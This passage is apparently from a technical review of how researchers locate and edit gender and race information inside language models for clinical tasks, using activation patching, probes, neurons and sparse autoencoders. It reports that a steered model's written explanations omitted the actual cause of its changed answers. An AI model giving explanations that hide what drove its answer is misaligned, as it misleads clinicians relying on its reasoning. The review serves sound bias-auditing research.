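Editing a single layer was enough to change most patients' gender in all of the models, but the layer differed from model to model. It was early in Llama and past the middle in the larger OLMo model, so researchers have to repeat the search for every model they want to edit.

### Gender that a word only implies

Activations from words other than "Male" can also change a patient's sex. Ahsan and colleagues took one from "prostate" in a request for a patient with prostate cancer and inserted it into requests about sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis. When they scaled it up, every patient was again male. Activations can also make patients female. Only 8% of OLMo's colon cancer patients were women, but inserting an activation from "preeclampsia" raised that share to 96%, and doubling the activation raised it to 100%.

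Ahsan and colleagues then tried the "prostate" activation on non-medical sentences, such as "The nurse was fired because". OLMo had continued 46 of these sentences with a female pronoun. They used 20 of them to choose a strength of five times the original activation, then tested it on the other 26. The model switched to a male pronoun in 25 of those, and in the remaining one at seven times the original strength.

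So at least part of what "prostate" adds at layer 18 is a general signal for maleness, which affects pronouns as well as the sex of patients. This makes the signal easier to find but harder to edit narrowly. If a researcher strengthened it to make more of the arthritis patients male, the edit could also change the pronouns the model uses for nurses.

### Control is not correction

Ahsan and colleagues patched OLMo so that every multiple sclerosis patient was male, which shows that they found a way to control the patient's gender but doesn't correct the model. About 76% of multiple sclerosis patients are women, so OLMo's original 94% was 18 percentage points too high, and the patched model's 0% was 76 points too low.

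For made-up patients, a researcher could easily get closer to the target by applying the patch to a random 19% of requests, which would make about 24% of the patients men. This doesn't help with a real patient, whose sex is already in the chart. The model needs to give that information the right weight, and a patch that changes "female" to "male" doesn't do that.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of a patch determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. If inserting an activation restores a behaviour, the activation is sufficient for it. To show that the activation is necessary, a researcher has to replace it in a run where the behaviour already occurs and see whether the behaviour stops. The "Male" patch is a test of sufficiency. Someone who wants to remove an unjustified difference also needs evidence of necessity,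 because the model may have other ways of getting the same information to the output.

### Race is harder to locate

Ahsan and colleagues repeated the search for race with two diseases. OLMo made 69% of sarcoidosis patients Black, compared with about 38% in a US study, and 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 21%. This time the high rewrite scores were around layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, and involved several tokens.

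How well a patch worked depended a lot on the target race. For hepatitis B, a patch at layer 4 alone made 98% of the patients Hispanic, but a similar patch made only 13% of them White, or 48% when doubled. At layer 19, the Hispanic patch worked only 1% of the time. No tested setting made more than 61% of hepatitis B patients or 70% of sarcoidosis patients White.

Patching neighbouring layers together often helped. Patching layers 18, 19 and 20 together raised the share of hepatitis B patients who were Hispanic from 1% to 98%. In the other models, patching several layers also worked much better than patching one, averaged over the target races. In Gemma, for example, the share of sarcoidosis patients with the intended race rose from 24% to 91%.

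Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about race is more dispersed than information about gender. That is probably right, but it doesn't fully explain why, around layer 4, patching the neighbouring layers as well reduced the share of Hispanic patients from 98% to 20%. If each layer held part of the information, patching more of them shouldn't make the result so much worse. The patches may interfere with each other, or the single-layer patch may have worked partly for some reason other than a clean signal for "Hispanic". This is one reason later studies use sparse autoencoder latents or subspaces, which combine several directions, to find where race is represented.

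### Depression risk and diagnosis

Made-up patients are a simple test, so Ahsan and colleagues also tried two clinical tasks. For the first, they took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. They left out summaries that mentioned depression or conditions specific to one sex. For the gender test, they also replaced words like "she" and "Mrs." with "patient", then used patching to make the same patient "male" or "female".

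A hospital summary mentions many conditions, so there was no single disease name to patch as before. Instead, they replaced the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race, with activations at double strength. They chose these settings using 100 summaries.

The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for patients patched as female than for the same patients patched as male. It predicted a risk 8.25 points more often for patients patched as Black than as White. When the prompt stated the patient's demographics instead, the differences were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

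These measurements show the size of the model's gap between women and men, but not how much of it is unjustified. Depression is more common in women, so a small gap could be reasonable when the notes are ambiguous. Ahsan and colleagues had no correct answers for these patients, so they could not check whether it was.

The patched and stated effects agree closely for gender, but the patched race effect is almost twice as large as the stated one. One possible explanation is the kind of hidden bias that Ahsan and colleagues hoped to expose, in which the model limits the effect of race only when a prompt mentions it.

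The strength of the patch could also explain it. The patch was twice as strong as the normal effect of the word "Black" in a prompt, and it came right before the answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions push activations outside the range that a model normally produces, and showed in small constructed examples that such activations can trigger otherwise inactive parts of a network. "Black" and "White" are also colour words, so their activations may represent more than race.

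The difference could also be noise. The patched race figure averages four wordings of the question, with a reported spread of 5.8 points, while the stated figure comes from a single wording. If the spread is a standard deviation, the standard error of the average is about 2.9 points, and the two race figures are less than 1.5 standard errors apart. So 8.25 points seems like weak evidence of a hidden bias larger than the visible one. It would help to repeat the test with the patch at normal strength, the same four wordings for stated race, and a patch from an unrelated word as a control.

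It isn't clear how often the race patch worked, either. When asked to state the patient's demographics, the model named the intended gender about 95% of the time but the intended race only about 78% of the time, and it never named the opposite one. If some patches failed, the race effect should be smaller, not larger.

For the other task, diagnosis, Ahsan and colleagues took one teaching case for gender and one for race, and had the model produce 500 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between male and female patients and by 0.08 places between Black and White patients. Both differences were statistically significant, and the trend was similar when the prompt stated the demographics. However, the 0.08 difference is very small, and one case per attribute is weak evidence about diagnosis in general.

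### From a probe to individual neurons

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, used probes to find individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP layer. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, three open models from different countries.

They first averaged the model's last-layer activations over all the tokens in each text, then trained a linear probe on these averages to predict which racial or ethnic group the text referred to. The probe learns a direction $w_c$ for each group $c$. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more likely the probe is to choose that group.

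They then looked for neurons that push activations in the same direction. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

The vector $v_j$ is fixed after training, and $a_j(x)$ is how active neuron $j$ is on the current text. Hu and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last four MLP layers by the cosine similarity between $v_j$ and $w_c$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They took the top 20 neurons for each group, checked which words each one makes more likely, and kept the neurons whose words were clearly linked to the group.

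They tried this first on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated toxic statements about minorities. The probes picked the right group out of four 75% to 78% of the time. Some of the neurons found this way promote plain labels like "Asian" or "Hispanic". One neuron in Llama promotes Chinese surnames, and neurons associated with Native Americans in all three models promote words like "colonial".

Neurons linked to words for a demographic group did not always respond to statements about that group. The Latino neurons in Llama and Qwen were clearly active on statements about Latinos. But in several models, the neurons for Asian and Native American people were only weakly active, or had negative activity, on statements about the corresponding group.

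### Direct and indirect mentions of race in clinical notes

Hu and colleagues then used C-REACT, a collection of 17,281 annotated sentences from the MIMIC-III database of hospital records. Some sentences state the patient's race directly ("42 yo AA female"), while others only suggest it, for example by saying that the patient needed an interpreter or came from another country. Only the White, Black and Asian groups had enough examples.

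Probes for direct mentions were right 90% to 94% of the time, and probes for indirect mentions 76% to 82%. The high figures for direct mentions are partly due to uneven group sizes. Mistral's probe for direct mentions was right 91% of the time, but its macro-F1 score, which gives each group equal weight, was 0.70 out of 1.

The direct probes were associated with words like "African" and "Asian", and the indirect ones with places like Haiti, Vietnam and Russia. Russia appeared because Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in this dataset. An indirect probe trained on data from a hospital with many Polish or Italian patients would probably learn a different direction for White, so the direction partly depends on which hospital's patients are in the data.

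Hu and colleagues tested whether the neurons affected the output by asking each model to guess the patient's race from a sentence with only indirect cues. Llama misidentified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same error 27 times, while Mistral's most common error was calling White patients Black, which it did 16 times.

They then flipped the neurons associated with the wrong answer. If a neuron's activity was positive, they multiplied it by −5, and if it was already negative, they multiplied it by 5. Either way, the neuron then pushed strongly against its usual words. They also tried factors of 10 and 20. These are the results for the neurons found through direct mentions, tested on the patients whom each model had misclassified:

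| Model | Most common error | Correct after flipping at factor 5 | Effect of stronger flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patients called Asian | 100% | 63% of answers unusable at factor 20 |
| Mistral-7B | White patients called Black | 75% | More patients called Asian |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patients called Asian | About 80% | Some unusable answers at factor 20 |

Flipping these neurons removed the original wrong label completely, though in Mistral and Llama some patients still didn't get the right one. Flipping the neurons found through indirect mentions left some of the original errors in all three models. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network also support these broader cues and can compensate for the flipped neurons. Some of the unusable answers began with "Russian", so the model had detected the cue but failed to turn it into one of the allowed labels.

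The test made even the successful corrections easier to achieve. All the patients in these common errors were White, and Llama had three options, so an edit that made it very hard to answer "Asian" left only "White" and "Black". Hu and colleagues tested the edit only on misclassified patients, so we don't know how many Asian patients would have lost a correct label. The neurons are also in the last four layers, close to the output, so flipping them may mostly stop Llama from writing a particular word without changing how it uses race in earlier layers.

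A neuron's activity was a poor guide to its role. In Qwen, the Asian neurons identified from direct mentions had an average activity of 6.0 when the model correctly classified a White patient, but only 3.9 when it correctly classified an Asian patient. In Llama, the neurons identified from indirect mentions were more active than those identified from direct mentions, but flipping them had less effect.

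Hu and colleagues say they didn't test whether the neurons that affect a model's guess about a patient's race also affect its diagnoses or treatment recommendations. Their study therefore shows where some racial labels come from in these models, but it doesn't identify the source of biased medical advice.

### Why a probe can find information that the model doesn't use

Suppose that changing "man" to "woman" in a note changes an activation by $\delta$. A probe with direction $w$ can detect the change if $w \cdot \delta$ is large. If the change is small, its effect on the answer is roughly

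$$\Delta(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}) \approx u \cdot \delta$$

where $u$ is the direction to which the remaining layers are sensitive for this question. Nothing forces $w$ and $u$ to point the same way. In an activation with only two numbers, the patient's sex might change the first one while the later layers use only the second. A probe would then predict the patient's sex perfectly, and changing the first number would have no effect on the answer.

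An activation's position can also prevent it from affecting the output. After the last layer, the model computes the next word from the final token alone, so the last-layer activations of all the other tokens can't affect it. Yet Hu and colleagues' probes used an average over every token at that layer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of models that count objects in images, probes could recover the count from certain last-layer activations, but patching those activations didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

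A probe may also detect something that correlates with the attribute, as with Russian speakers and White patients, and a complicated probe can find patterns in noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, recommends using the simplest probe possible and training a second one on random labels. If the second probe does almost as well, the first one's accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the attribute.

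A language model can represent much more demographic information than it uses. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied how Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of different groups of Americans. A probe on a single attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did. But replacing the person's entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. When Robbani patched this head for groups defined by race and religion, the predictions moved in the wrong direction and did worse than with random heads in all 12 pairs of groups. These results show that a head can be a bad place to edit even when a probe on it is accurate, though the study used opinion questions and patched only one model.

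In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can detect in a model and what the model uses. They studied a different topic, Gemma-2-9B's "True" or "False" answers to factual statements. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%.

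### Choosing a method

A probe is a good choice for a hospital that only wants to know whether race is still detectable after it deletes the label from its notes. It can also narrow down where to patch in a long note, since patching every token at every layer would take tens of thousands of runs. Anyone planning to edit the model should first patch the most promising places and check the output. A single MLP layer is a reasonable place to start looking for sex, but the search for race should cover several layers from the beginning. Neither Ahsan and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues looked at age.

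The search should also include the model's attention components, which Ahsan and colleagues didn't patch. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes work by other researchers that found gender bias mainly in attention heads in the last layers, generally the last four in GPT-2. Both sets of results may be right, since a model can add an association in one component and move it to the answer in another.

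The layer where a model stores information may not be the best layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in an older model, GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding a measure of where each fact seemed to be stored raised this only to 94.8%. They edited the model's weights instead of its activations, so the result may not fully apply to steering, but it is still a good reason to try several layers and pick the one that works best on separate test cases.

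### Signs that the search has failed

The most useful check on a direction is to compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) tested directions meant to reduce stereotyped answers. The direction for age lowered the rate of such answers by 3 percentage points, while random directions barely changed it. The direction for religion did no better than random ones.

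An edit that works only at high strength is also a bad sign, especially if the model starts giving unusable answers, as Qwen did at factor 20. The doubled patch in OLMo is a milder case because the text stayed fluent, but fluency doesn't show that the model reached its answer in the normal way.

Another warning sign is that the location changes when the researcher rewords the prompt or scores the patch differently. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that such choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Agreement between probing and patching is reassuring only if the effect is specific to the location. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of writing styles associated with women and men, both methods pointed to the early layers. However, patching layer 22 shifted the output almost as much as patching the early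 layers, so the agreement does little to narrow down the location.

Finally, the difference between the two patients can remain after a researcher blocks the supposed location, even when the researcher has found the right location. The same information may reach the answer by another route, or later layers may compensate for the missing part, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls self-repair. In either case, editing that location alone won't fix the model.

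## What sparse autoencoders show about race in clinical notes

Race is hard to find in individual neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one concept usually involves many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to re-express a model's activations as features that are easier to interpret. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used them on hospital notes and found a feature linked to Black patients. Strengthening this feature greatly changed what the models wrote about a patient, but removing it hardly changed their answers about real notes.

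### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $f(x)$, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each number $f_i(x)$ is a latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero, and each one that stays active adds its own fixed direction, $d_i$, to the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. A typical training objective is to minimise

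$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the number of active latents, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$. A higher penalty makes the description of each activation shorter but less accurate.

Researchers infer what each latent means after training, from the text on which it is active, and a latent can easily have more than one meaning. If two things often appear together, the sparsity penalty favours a single latent that covers both. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents. A latent is therefore one possible description of what a model represents.

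Ahsan and Wallace used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2 models. They studied two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 16,000 latents for each.

### Finding a latent for Black patients

To find out which latents are related to race, they trained a probe on the latents instead of on the raw activations:

1. They took one discharge summary per adult patient from MIMIC-III, using only patients who reported their race as White or Black.
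2. They ran each summary through the model and encoded the activation of every token.
3. For each latent, they kept the highest value it reached anywhere in the summary.
4. They trained a logistic regression to predict the patient's race from these values, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

In both models, the most predictive latent was one for the term "African-American". Ahsan and Wallace call it the Black latent. Some of the other top predictors, such as references to family relationships or descriptions of a patient as "interactive", had no obvious connection to race. These may reflect how staff write about different patients, as in the nursing notes that Adam and colleagues studied.

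The Black latent alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. In random pairs of one Black and one White patient, the latent would be higher for the Black patient 63% and 72% of the time, respectively. An AUROC of 0.63 seems fairly modest, though Ahsan and Wallace describe the correlation as strong. Adam and colleagues' classifiers did better even without explicit racial terms, but on different notes.

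The AUROC doesn't establish that the latent mostly detects indirect cues, even though only 4.3% of the summaries state the patient's race. If a tenth of the patients were Black and all the explicit mentions were in their summaries, 43% of Black patients' summaries would state their race. A latent that responded only to those statements would then have an AUROC of about 0.71. The words that activate the latent are better evidence of what it detects.

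To interpret those words, Ahsan and Wallace first had to rewrite the latents' descriptions. The public website Neuronpedia describes Gemma Scope's latents based on general text, and some of these descriptions are misleading for clinical notes. One latent had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it was often active on heart valve replacements. Another was described as being about highway development, but it was active on words like "bypass" and had more to do with blood flow and dialysis.

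For each latent, they gave Llama-3.1-70B the ten clinical passages that activated it most and ten that didn't activate it, and asked for a new description. They then scored each description by whether it helped a model predict which other passages would activate the latent. Anyone selecting latents by their labels should probably do the same.

### Medical and stigmatizing associations in one latent

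The Black latent was strongly active on "Black" and "African-American". It was also active on preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that develops during pregnancy), both of which are more common in Black patients in the US. But other passages that activated it described cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the pattern isn't limited to Gemma.

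Zeroing the latent removes its link to gestational hypertension along with its link to prison, so zeroing can't remove only the stigma. The medical link isn't always useful, though, since it can lead a model to exaggerate how many patients with a condition are Black.

It is hard to tell whether the model itself combines these associations or the autoencoder has put separate ones into a single latent. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that the model combines them, since they found neurons with similar mixtures without using an autoencoder, including one in Qwen that promotes "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". This evidence is not conclusive, because individual neurons often mix unrelated concepts too.

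The examples also don't show whether the latent is active in a White patient's note. An activation depends on the earlier text, so the latent might be active on "cocaine" only when something has already suggested that the patient is Black. If it is equally active for a White patient, the word itself carries part of the model's signal for Black identity. Researchers could check this by running the same passage with the patient's race swapped.

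Medical image models have a similar problem. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models that process images such as retinal photographs. In one dataset, two of the five latents that best predicted glaucoma were also among the five that best predicted age. Another top glaucoma latent in that dataset was the strongest age latent in a different one. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so some overlap is medically reasonable. But whether a latent appears to track disease or age can depend on which patients are in the data.

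### Making a patient "more Black"

Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether the Black latent affects what a model writes. They gave each model short accounts of patients' hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, answer "Yes" or "No", and explain its answer.

To steer the model, they encoded its activation $h$ as a list of latents $z$ and increased only the Black latent, $z_r$:

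$$z'_i = z_i + \mathbf{1}_{i=r}\,\alpha\, z_{\max}, \qquad h' = W z' + b$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the highest value of any latent in that activation and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The term $\mathbf{1}_{i=r}$ is 1 for the Black latent and 0 for the others. The decoder, with weights $W$ and constant $b$, then turns the changed latent values back into an activation.

These are the results for 500 hospital stays:

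| Model | Latent increased | Change in "Yes" answers | Outputs that named the intended race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Black | +51 percentage points | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | White | −1 point | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | White | +9 points | 100% |

The effect is very large, partly because of how they chose the steering strength, $\alpha$. They tried a range of values on 100 separate cases and scored each by the share of "Yes" answers divided by the text's perplexity. This favours a strength that makes the model answer "Yes" as often as possible while the text stays fluent. The results therefore show how far the latent can push the model, not how much a patient's race matters without steering.

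Increasing the Black latent may also change more than race. The latent is active on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so increasing it may directly add an association with violence. The model could then answer "Yes" without inferring that answer from the patient's race. In the larger model, "Yes" answers rose by 80 points although only 78% of outputs called the patient Black, so at least a few patients got a new answer without the label.

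Stating the patient's race in the text and asking the same question would be a cleaner test. Increasing a latent for violence or prison that has no link to race would also help. If that raised the "Yes" rate just as much, the original result would be weaker evidence of racial bias.

The White latent is an imperfect control. Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a suitable one in the middle layers, where the candidates were also active on phrases like "white blood cell", so they used layers 19 and 31. In the larger model, the strength was 0.9, compared with 0.06 for the Black latent. Still, these runs make it less likely that simply rebuilding an activation with an autoencoder causes the "Yes" answers. Running the middle-layer autoencoder with $\alpha = 0$ would test that directly.

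None of the models' written explanations mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model first answered "No" because nothing in the note suggested a risk. After steering, it answered "Yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. The note was the same both times, so these details can't explain why the answer changed. Even if the latent worked through violence rather than race, the explanation left out the cause. Doctors therefore can't conclude that race had no effect just because a model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

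### Fewer Black patients in invented cases

To test whether removing the latent reduces bias, Ahsan and Wallace again had the model invent patients. They chose three conditions that strongly activated the Black latent and generated 500 patients for each, first with the unedited model and then with the latent set to zero (ablation). For comparison, they also prompted the unedited model to avoid demographics that "solely reflect stereotypes or stigmatization" associated with the condition.

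| Condition | Model | Share of Black patients before | With the prompt | With the latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the latent lowered the share of Black patients by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 18 for the prompt. Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better, which is reasonable when the model starts at 99%. But they don't set a target, so an edit that produced no Black patients would get the best score.

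If 14% of women in a population are Black and they are three times as likely as other women to have fibroids, about 33% of the women with fibroids should be Black, which gives a rough target. On those assumptions, 73% is an improvement on 99% but still more than twice the target. An edit that reduced the share to 5% would score better than one that reduced it to 33%, even though it would be less accurate.

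This task is also unusually well suited to the edit, because it measures whether the model writes that a patient is Black, and the ablated latent represents exactly that term. The edit could work by making the model less likely to write "Black", without changing how race affects a medical judgement.

### Real notes and pain cases

Ahsan and Wallace then tried tasks in which the text already states the patient's race. From accounts of hospital stays, they asked whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. They used 437 accounts for cocaine abuse and just over 220 for each of the others. They also used 100 matched pairs of cases from Q-Pain, in which every patient should receive pain medication. For each case, they compared a Black and a White version of the same patient.

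The researchers treat race as irrelevant in all of these tasks. That is clearly right for Q-Pain but debatable for gestational hypertension. They wanted the model to look only for evidence in the patient's own record, but they asked it whether the patient is "at risk" and excluded accounts that discussed hypertension. Northeastern University's article about the study, *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, gives gestational hypertension as an example of a condition for which race can matter. A small gap between the two versions could therefore be justified.

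This time they removed several latents at once. They used the rewritten descriptions to find latents related to race or ethnicity and discarded false positives by hand, which left seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. To measure the effect, they used the fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD:

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after ablation}}{\text{logit difference before ablation}}$$

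If ablation reduces the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" from 4 to 3, FLDD is 25%. If nothing changes, it is zero.

| Task | Model | Black–White gap in logit difference before | FLDD | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 0.15 | 0.8% | No clear change |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 2.9% | 0.05 |
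| Q-Pain | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.01% | No clear change |
| Q-Pain | Gemma-2-9B | −0.20 | 0.3% | No clear change |

All the gaps before ablation were statistically significant, but most were small. When "Yes" and "No" are about equally likely, a gap of 0.15 corresponds to roughly 4 percentage points and a gap of 0.51 to about 13. In the pain cases, the smaller model was more likely to offer medication to Black patients than to White patients, while the reverse was true of the larger model.

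FLDD is a poor measure of whether an edit reduces bias, because it compares the model's answers before and after the edit rather than between the two patients. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the Black patient and 3.8 for the White patient. An edit that lowers only the first to 3.8 removes the gap, but FLDD is only 5% for the Black patient and zero for the White patient. An edit that lowers both by 2 leaves the gap unchanged, but FLDD is at least 50% for each patient.

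The last column of the table is therefore more informative. Ablation removed about 17% of the gap for gestational hypertension and 10% for fibroids, more than the FLDD figures suggest, but most of the bias remained. Removing race latents from five consecutive layers at once hardly changed the FLDD, which reached at most 3.0%.

Prompting the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task it overcorrected, and the model became more inclined to answer "Yes" for White patients. A hospital choosing between these two methods should probably start with the prompt, then check each task for overcorrection.

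Ahsan hopes that doctors could use an autoencoder as a warning system, and Northeastern University quotes her as saying that it will "light up" when race is informing the output. But an active latent, like a probe, shows only that the information is present. In these tasks, removing any single race latent shifted the logit difference by about 0.07 at most, so a warning based on these latents would often appear when they had almost no effect on the output, and a mention of cocaine in the note might also trigger it.

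### Why removing the latents changed so little

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model's representation of race may be more dispersed in complex tasks and more entangled with clinical concepts. Their steering results partly support this. Increasing the Black latent in the middle layer was enough to change the patient's race in most outputs, so that layer influences the answer. Removing the race latents from the same layer left most of the gap in place, so the model must have had other ways to use information about race.

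Ahsan and Wallace wrote the patient's race into the text in one place, but attention in the earlier layers can repeatedly copy it to other tokens before the middle of the network. There it may take forms that the chosen latents don't capture. Hu and colleagues also found cues about race spread over many neurons and mixed with cues about language and geography.

A better autoencoder might capture more of these forms. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 20 activations from the same two Gemma-2 models, using 195,000 medical questions. Theirs explained 15% to 20% more of the variation in the activations than Gemma Scope did. Their latents included ones for specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis, while Gemma Scope's latents for the same text included ones for "often" and the articles "a" and "an". More of Gemma Scope's remaining error was also linearly predictable,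 which suggests it misses structure a better autoencoder could learn. But exam questions differ from hospital notes, and the study didn't test race.

General autoencoders can be more accurate than this. *PSF-Med* (2026) used one on a medical model, MedGemma 4B, and it left only 0.54% of the variation unexplained. But race may account for a tiny part of the variation, so even an autoencoder this accurate could fail to capture it.

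*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on clinical notes. The team looked for 17 broad disease categories, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, in 11 open models that read discharge summaries. In the Qwen models, the best single latent for a category had an average AUROC between 0.80 and 0.92, much higher than the Black latent's. Race is the harder task, though, because a discharge summary normally states the diagnosis but rarely the patient's race. Still, general autoencoders can clearly find some medical concepts. A new autoencoder that the team trained on a medical model recovered similar directions for all 17 categories.

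Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results also suggest that Ahsan and Wallace may have edited the wrong layers. Disease categories were about equally easy to detect throughout the Qwen models, but steering worked best between roughly 60% and 85% of the way through the network. In Qwen3-8B, steering moved the probability of the correct answer by 28 percentage points at one depth and only 2 at another, though the category was just as easy to detect at both. Ahsan and Wallace worked just before the halfway point, and their five-layer test barely reached this range. But in the Gemma models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, the best layers were in the first quarter of the network, and the effects there were much smaller. So it isn't obvious that a later layer would have worked better in Gemma-2.

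The choice of latents could also matter. Ahsan and Wallace selected them by description, which leaves out any latent that carries racial information but has a clinical description. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead combined all the latents that differed between notes inside and outside a category, weighted by the size of the difference. On the three models where they compared methods, the resulting direction worked better than one calculated from raw activations. The same approach might find more of the racial information, but it would also include any clinical concept that is more common in one group.

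Another possibility is that later layers undo the intervention's effect. Basu, Patel and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) after a similar failure in triage. They found 3,695 latents in Qwen2.5-7B that were associated with dangerous cases, then set the top 20 to the levels seen in cases the model had classified correctly. The model still missed all 79 emergencies it had missed before, and its 65 correct detections did not change.

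That is weak evidence of repair, because the edit may have been too small. About 1,455 latents were active on each token, compared with about 77 in *PSF-Med*, so the 20 edited latents were a small part of the description. The autoencoder was probably also poor, since Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 latents on only 62,662 activations. When they added a different direction at high strength in a later layer, they corrected 19 of the missed emergencies and lost 4 correct detections.

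Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a weak edit can look like a real null result. At one strength, steering changed 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma-3-4B, while a random direction changed 12. After they adjusted the strength to the size of the model's activations, steering changed 118 answers and slightly improved accuracy. They recommend always reporting how many answers changed.

The best explanation for Ahsan and Wallace's result seems to be that information about race is dispersed, since the same layer responded so strongly to steering. The autoencoder's quality and the choice of latents probably contributed too. Researchers could test how much by first training a new race probe on the activations after ablation. If the probe still predicted race well, the edit would have missed much of the information. They could then repeat the ablation with an autoencoder trained on hospital notes and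 see whether the gap shrinks further.

A more complete ablation could also remove information that the model needs to assess the patient, because some of the information about race may be in latents for pregnancy complications or kidney disease.

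## Removing or neutralizing an attribute, and what is lost

Most methods for removing an attribute from a model treat the attribute as a direction in the model's activations. A disease can shift activations along the same direction, in which case removing the patient's sex or race also removes some of the evidence for the disease. How much is lost depends on the edit, on how much the disease and attribute directions overlap, and on which patients the researchers used to estimate the attribute direction.

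### Estimating the direction

To find a direction for sex, researchers run the model on texts about men and texts about women and average the activations in each group. The difference between the averages, $\Delta$, points from one group to the other. Dividing it by its length gives a direction $u$ of length 1:

$$\Delta = m_{\text{men}} - m_{\text{women}}, \qquad u = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

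For an activation $v$, the dot product $v \cdot u$ is its position along this direction.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, calculated a separate direction for each layer, averaging over all tokens. They divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation before scaling it to length 1, so that a few highly variable numbers wouldn't dominate. This helped Google's Gemma-3 models keep more of their general ability after the edit.

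### Four ways to edit an activation

Additive steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$v' = v + \alpha u$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the activation towards the men's average and a negative one towards the women's. This shift can change how often a model's fictional patients are male, but it's a poor way to make the model treat two real patients alike. If a man's activation is 2 units further along $u$ than a woman's, adding the same amount to both leaves them 2 units apart.

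The effect can also be hard to predict. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024), one latent was active on the names of months, but adding its direction made Gemma-2-2B produce mostly the digits of years. The latent was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

Ablation removes the activation's position along the direction:

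$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

Ablation sets every patient's value along $u$ to zero, which removes the gap between men and women in that direction. But zero may be a very unusual value. If men average 11 and women average 9, later layers have never received a value close to zero. Karvonen and Marks found that ablation stopped Gemma-3 from giving valid answers, though it worked in two other models.

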